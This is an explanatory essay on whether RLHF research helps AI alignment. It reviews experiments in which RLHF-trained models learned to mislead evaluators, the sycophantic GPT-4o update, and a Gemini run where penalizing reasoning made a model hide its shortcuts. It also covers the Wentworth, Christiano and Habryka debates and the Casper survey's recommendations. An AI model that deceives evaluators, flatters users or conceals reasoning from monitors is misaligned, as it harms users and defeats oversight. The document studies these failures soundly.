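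They reran the setting that used general chatbot comparisons, this time with a newer model, written-out reasoning and the full story for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, though it had in their rerun of the original setup. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. Wen and colleagues replied that they had chosen the limits deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. They hadn't mentioned these limits in their paper, where they presented the setup as standard practice.

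The correction is convincing about accuracy, but it doesn't show how misleading the remaining errors are. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so wrong answers fell from 51 in 100 to 28, but nobody has measured how many of those 28 would fool a reader. This is the situation in the invented example, where errors fall by half and the remaining ones are harder to see.

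There is less evidence against the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but nobody has rerun the experiment without these faults. The reward was automatic and only imitated human checking, so the experiment tests the survey's claim about human approval indirectly. Together, the experiments show that RLHF can teach a model to mislead people when the grader can't check the answer. It is still unclear how often that happens in well-run training.

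Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim. They write that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

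This signal came from people, though they were users rating their own conversations rather than hired evaluators comparing answers. The case is closest to the survey's warning about testing. Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and checked measures including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. Those results and the company's other automated tests looked good, but none of the automated tests that could block a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

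OpenAI's account is limited evidence about the cause, because the company changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of their effects. The main reward signal had also been restraining the problem, so more reward training doesn't simply mean more flattery. Tests based on approval missed the behavior, but it was conspicuous once enough people were using the model. OpenAI knew something was wrong by Sunday, two days after the release, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. A subtler fault with the same cause might have stayed hidden longer.

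### Penalizing what a model writes about its shortcuts

Segerie's point 7, about opaque reasoning, seemed remote in January 2023. Leading models now routinely write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see what the models are doing. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this didn't mean that it took fewer shortcuts, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

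The penalty seems to have been applied automatically, without human evaluators, so the run doesn't test RLHF as the 2023 lists describe it. It does test the more general mechanism, that training against the visible sign of a fault can remove the sign and leave the fault. It also supports the worry behind point 7, although Segerie had expected RLHF to make reasoning opaque, and here the cause was a penalty on the reasoning itself. A developer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. Dragan, who also advised on the survey and co-wrote *When Your AIs Deceive You*, and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

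## Do the authors think research on RLHF helps?

Casper and colleagues think research on RLHF helps, as long as nobody relies on RLHF alone. Segerie sets the question aside in his post, although one of his twenty points is directly relevant. Alignment researchers had already been arguing about the question for months, and some thought RLHF did more harm than good.

### The software executive

The harshest criticism came from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022), he calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among proposals for aligning AI. Engineers in most fields build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives advanced AI if this process works, so he is mostly interested in how it could fail.

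Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive's scheme for reducing errors. The executive pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers' obvious response is to stop the program from reporting errors. The program then fails silently, customers are no better off, and the executive no longer knows what needs fixing. Wentworth argues that RLHF, with a model in place of the developers, will probably fix some problems in the short term and make the rest much harder to see. The model doesn't have to be clever for this to happen, because training favors whatever people systematically overlook.

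The analogy leaves out the customers, who can complain. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had looked good, but within two days of the release the company knew something was wrong. Wentworth partly anticipates this objection. He grants that real organizations hide problems all the time and that humanity has survived it. But he says that the problems often come out only through a disaster, and that nobody in the twentieth century could have caused one that killed everyone. His argument is therefore much stronger for a fault that first appears in a catastrophe than for one that annoys users every day.

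Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied under Wentworth's post that the argument was "structurally invalid". Wentworth had divided the possible futures into those where trial and error works and those where it fails, which rules out from the start that RLHF could make the difference. In Ngo's view, RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so the balance matters. He pictured a scale of how well trial and error works, with a threshold humanity must reach to survive. Better RLHF moves developers up the scale, but only to a point. He tended to think the threshold lay within the range where RLHF helps, if people didn't overuse it.

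Wentworth answered with a different argument, that companies will fix the faults their customers notice, largely by collecting bad cases and training them away, whether or not any alignment researcher studies RLHF. He thought extra research would matter only if this ordinary effort fell slightly short and the research closed the gap, and that such cases were rare enough to ignore. When Ngo pressed him, he added that trial and error would almost certainly fail anyway. Ngo said that the borderline cases might still be the ones to aim for, even if they made up 5% of the possibilities instead of 50%.

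If research on RLHF had a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, its benefit would be enormous. To argue against it, Wentworth therefore has to show that the chance is much lower or that the researchers could spend their time better. He did argue that doing slightly more of what companies already do is almost never the best use of time. His second argument also weakens his first, because if companies would train away the visible faults without these researchers, they would also hide the others without them. Researchers who study RLHF would then do little harm as well as little good.

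### Christiano's defense

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, answered the critics in January 2023 with *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He says he always meant RLHF as a first step. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because it is hard to evaluate the consequences of an action and because a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted other people to work on these problems. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical for "more boring reasons", so the deeper problems didn't interest them. He considered a demonstration with feedback generated by an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

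Part of Christiano's case is that it is hard to interest people in a problem RLHF won't solve if nobody has tried RLHF or observed the problem. He also thinks the safety community takes weak arguments about future failures too seriously, and that building the system and studying it is a better way to find out. The more ambitious proposals he favors also use a reward learned from an expensive judge. These include debate and recursive reward modeling, which uses AI systems trained on human feedback to help people evaluate more capable ones.

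Christiano also responds to the claim that RLHF "covers up problems". He says researchers can still train models without it. They can also train a model on the judgments of weak overseers and have stronger overseers check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading people. He doubts that visible faults would force anyone to find a deep fix, since cruder tricks would remove most of the same faults as RLHF. A company without RLHF would use those tricks or adopt RLHF later.

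The point about weak overseers has held up well. Wen and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment this way. But the approach works only where a stronger check exists, and Wentworth worries most about systems for which there may be none. The point about untrained models is less reassuring, because researchers can examine a model before RLHF, but the public and most policymakers see only the version after it.

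Christiano concedes that most of these benefits aren't real if the whole approach is impractical, but he doesn't believe it is. He says almost all the arguments against it apply to systems beyond human level, and it isn't clear how far beyond. Critics also rely on the idea that a model will learn to fake good behavior during training despite simple countermeasures. He calls this a completely open empirical question and thinks existing arguments can't justify 90% confidence in it rather than 50%.

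He doesn't defend all work on RLHF, however. Improving it is not "automatically 'alignment'", he writes, and each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He is particularly excited about work on:

- rare failures with very high stakes
- correct answers in areas where people can't easily judge them
- models that seem to know something they aren't telling
- small laboratory versions of the behavior that could eventually be catastrophic

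### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Critics also said that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. In January 2023, Christiano thought the effect was small, because RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" and training on good examples worked nearly as well. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on both RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He calls both figures wild guesses.

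He also thinks that holding RLHF back would have had a downside, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, so time gained early on is worth less than it seems.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was "very confused" by this, because ChatGPT had come out less than two months earlier. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he valued ChatGPT's effect at something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also didn't accept that someone else would soon have done the same. No other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline since GPT-3, apart from Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff came from OpenAI. (He gave the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT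 as a year and a half. It was nearly two and a half, which helps his case.)

Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant, it was easy to use, and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The two turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Habryka put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted this. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was several times more harmful than ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly toward general AI.

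They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the later one was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. But the earlier model had apparently been trained to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so the comparison shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning, not the full effect of human feedback. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models.

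Habryka seems right that RLHF was worth a lot to a company with a product. OpenAI's contractors had preferred a small model with RLHF to one without it that was more than a hundred times larger. But the more valuable RLHF was, the less likely it seems that companies would have gone without it for long. So Christiano's low estimate may be roughly right even if he underrated RLHF, because the estimate depends on how much sooner RLHF arrived.

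### Segerie changes his mind

On November 4, 2022, Segerie asked on LessWrong, "Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment?" (GreaterWrong, 2022). Outer alignment means giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. Segerie wrote that RLHF solved 80% of outer alignment and that he expected RLHF to be part of the solution. He had to give a presentation on it the next day and couldn't understand why the community was so divided. He accepted that people can't supervise what they don't understand, but he thought the robot hand that fooled its evaluators was a very weak counterexample, since anyone could see in the clip that the hand was empty.

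Less than three months later, he cited the same hand in his *Compendium of problems with RLHF* as an example of incentivized deception. He seems to have been persuaded largely by the replies to his question, since he put several into the list nearly word for word. One reader had objected that RLHF leaves undefined almost the whole process that determines the reward, and this became part of point 15. Another had said that the hard part in practice is getting people to reward the right thing at sufficient scale, which became point 12.

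He also takes his main reason for counting RLHF as progress from the thread, where Ngo comments that a reward learned from people can "withstand more optimization pressure" than one written by hand. This means a policy can be optimized harder for it before the results go wrong. This modest claim fits his verdict that vanilla RLHF is insufficient but that RLHF could still be a useful building block in a larger plan.

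Segerie's point 8 bears on whether the research does more good than harm. He writes that reinforcement learning makes models more capable and "has already burnt timelines", meaning that it has used up some of the time left before AI becomes dangerous. He doesn't estimate how much time. He clearly thought RLHF research did some harm, but his post is not a verdict against it.

In a May 2024 draft of a textbook chapter on strategies for AI safety, Segerie describes the impact of RLHF as still debated and doesn't take a side. He writes that the impact might be negative because RLHF may create an illusion of alignment, which would make a deceptive model even harder to spot. This is close to Wentworth's argument, which Segerie had not made in 2023. He also warns that success in making GPT-4 follow instructions may be weak evidence about the most worrying risks, since many of the failures people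 fear would appear only in more advanced systems.

### What Casper and colleagues recommend

Casper and colleagues are more positive. They see the room for progress on the tractable problems as a reason for "concerted work and optimism", and they expect RLHF to keep a major role in AI. They also cite Christiano's description of RLHF as a basic solution that makes it easier to work on harder problems. But they write that relying on RLHF without further safety techniques "risks doubling-down on flawed approaches to AI alignment".

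When the team announced the survey on LessWrong, they added that RLHF had not turned out to be a stepping stone to more robust techniques. Instead, it seemed to have undergone "a sort of 'capabilities capture'", in which its contribution to capabilities had become more prominent than its contribution to safety. The corresponding passage of the revised survey omits this sentence. The claim is an impression, and it would be hard to measure because the same training makes a model both more useful and better behaved. But it puts the team closer to Habryka's view than the survey alone suggests.

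The survey's main advice is defense in depth, which means using several safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. Casper and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that each slice covers the holes in another. But they acknowledge that it may be hard to find methods whose failures are uncorrelated with RLHF's, because many of its problems aren't unique to it.

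As an invented example, suppose that three safety measures each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of the faults get past all three. But if half of what each measure misses is the same 5% of faults, because nobody can see them, about 5% get past all three, which is fifty times as many. A fourth measure that missed the same 5% would make almost no difference.

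Many of the survey's suggestions share this blind spot to some degree. Using several reward models helps where their scores disagree, but models trained on the same ratings will all repeat an error that every evaluator missed. Training on carefully chosen examples depends on the judgment of the people who choose them. Filtering the pretraining data with a reward model introduces that model's mistakes earlier in training. Feedback from AI systems has its own blind spots. In adversarial testing, where testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, someone or something still has to recognize the misbehavior.

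Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems more independent because it doesn't depend on how good an answer looks. Casper and colleagues place some hope in it but call explaining AI behavior an unsolved problem. Wen and colleagues tried an internal detector on their misleading model, and it did little better than guessing. Checks against known facts, such as running a program on tests its author hasn't seen, are also more independent where possible. Defense in depth is still better than relying on RLHF alone, since many faults aren't in the shared blind spot. But it helps least with failures that people struggle to notice, which Casper and colleagues themselves warn about.

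### What companies should disclose

Outsiders can't judge whether a company's safety measures overlap if they don't know what the company does. Casper and colleagues therefore list eleven kinds of information that developers should give to the public or to auditors:

| Subject | What developers should disclose |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | The pretraining process and its data; how they chose and trained evaluators; how they chose the examples; the type of feedback; checks on quality and on agreement between evaluators |
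| Reward model | The loss function and its treatment of disagreement; test results |
| Policy | Test results, including for risky abilities such as deceiving a person |
| Wider safety measures | Internal and external audits; expected risks and failures; plans for monitoring and correction after release |

Casper et al. suggest disclosing information privately to auditors when publishing it could help others copy dangerous capabilities. They also discuss stronger government measures, including mandatory audits and a ban on releasing a model until it meets critical standards, as with new medicines in the United States. A reader of the announcement asked whether transparency was more important for RLHF than for other safety techniques. Casper replied that the main advantages of transparency weren't unique to RLHF, but that some of the details on the list were.

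Companies are still vague about those details. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, leaves out how much of the training depended on crowd workers' choices. The law doesn't require companies to disclose these details either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). These duties correspond roughly to the last row of the table. A company could fulfill all three without telling anyone who its evaluators were or how often they disagreed.

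Christiano has since become much more alarmed in public. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This doesn't amount to a change of mind about RLHF research. In his 2023 post, he already expected simple versions of the method to run into serious trouble. In the footnote he added later, he still called RLHF "great" but said people overestimate its practical effect. However, he had justified the early work as a step toward better methods, and a takeover within three years would leave little time to develop them.
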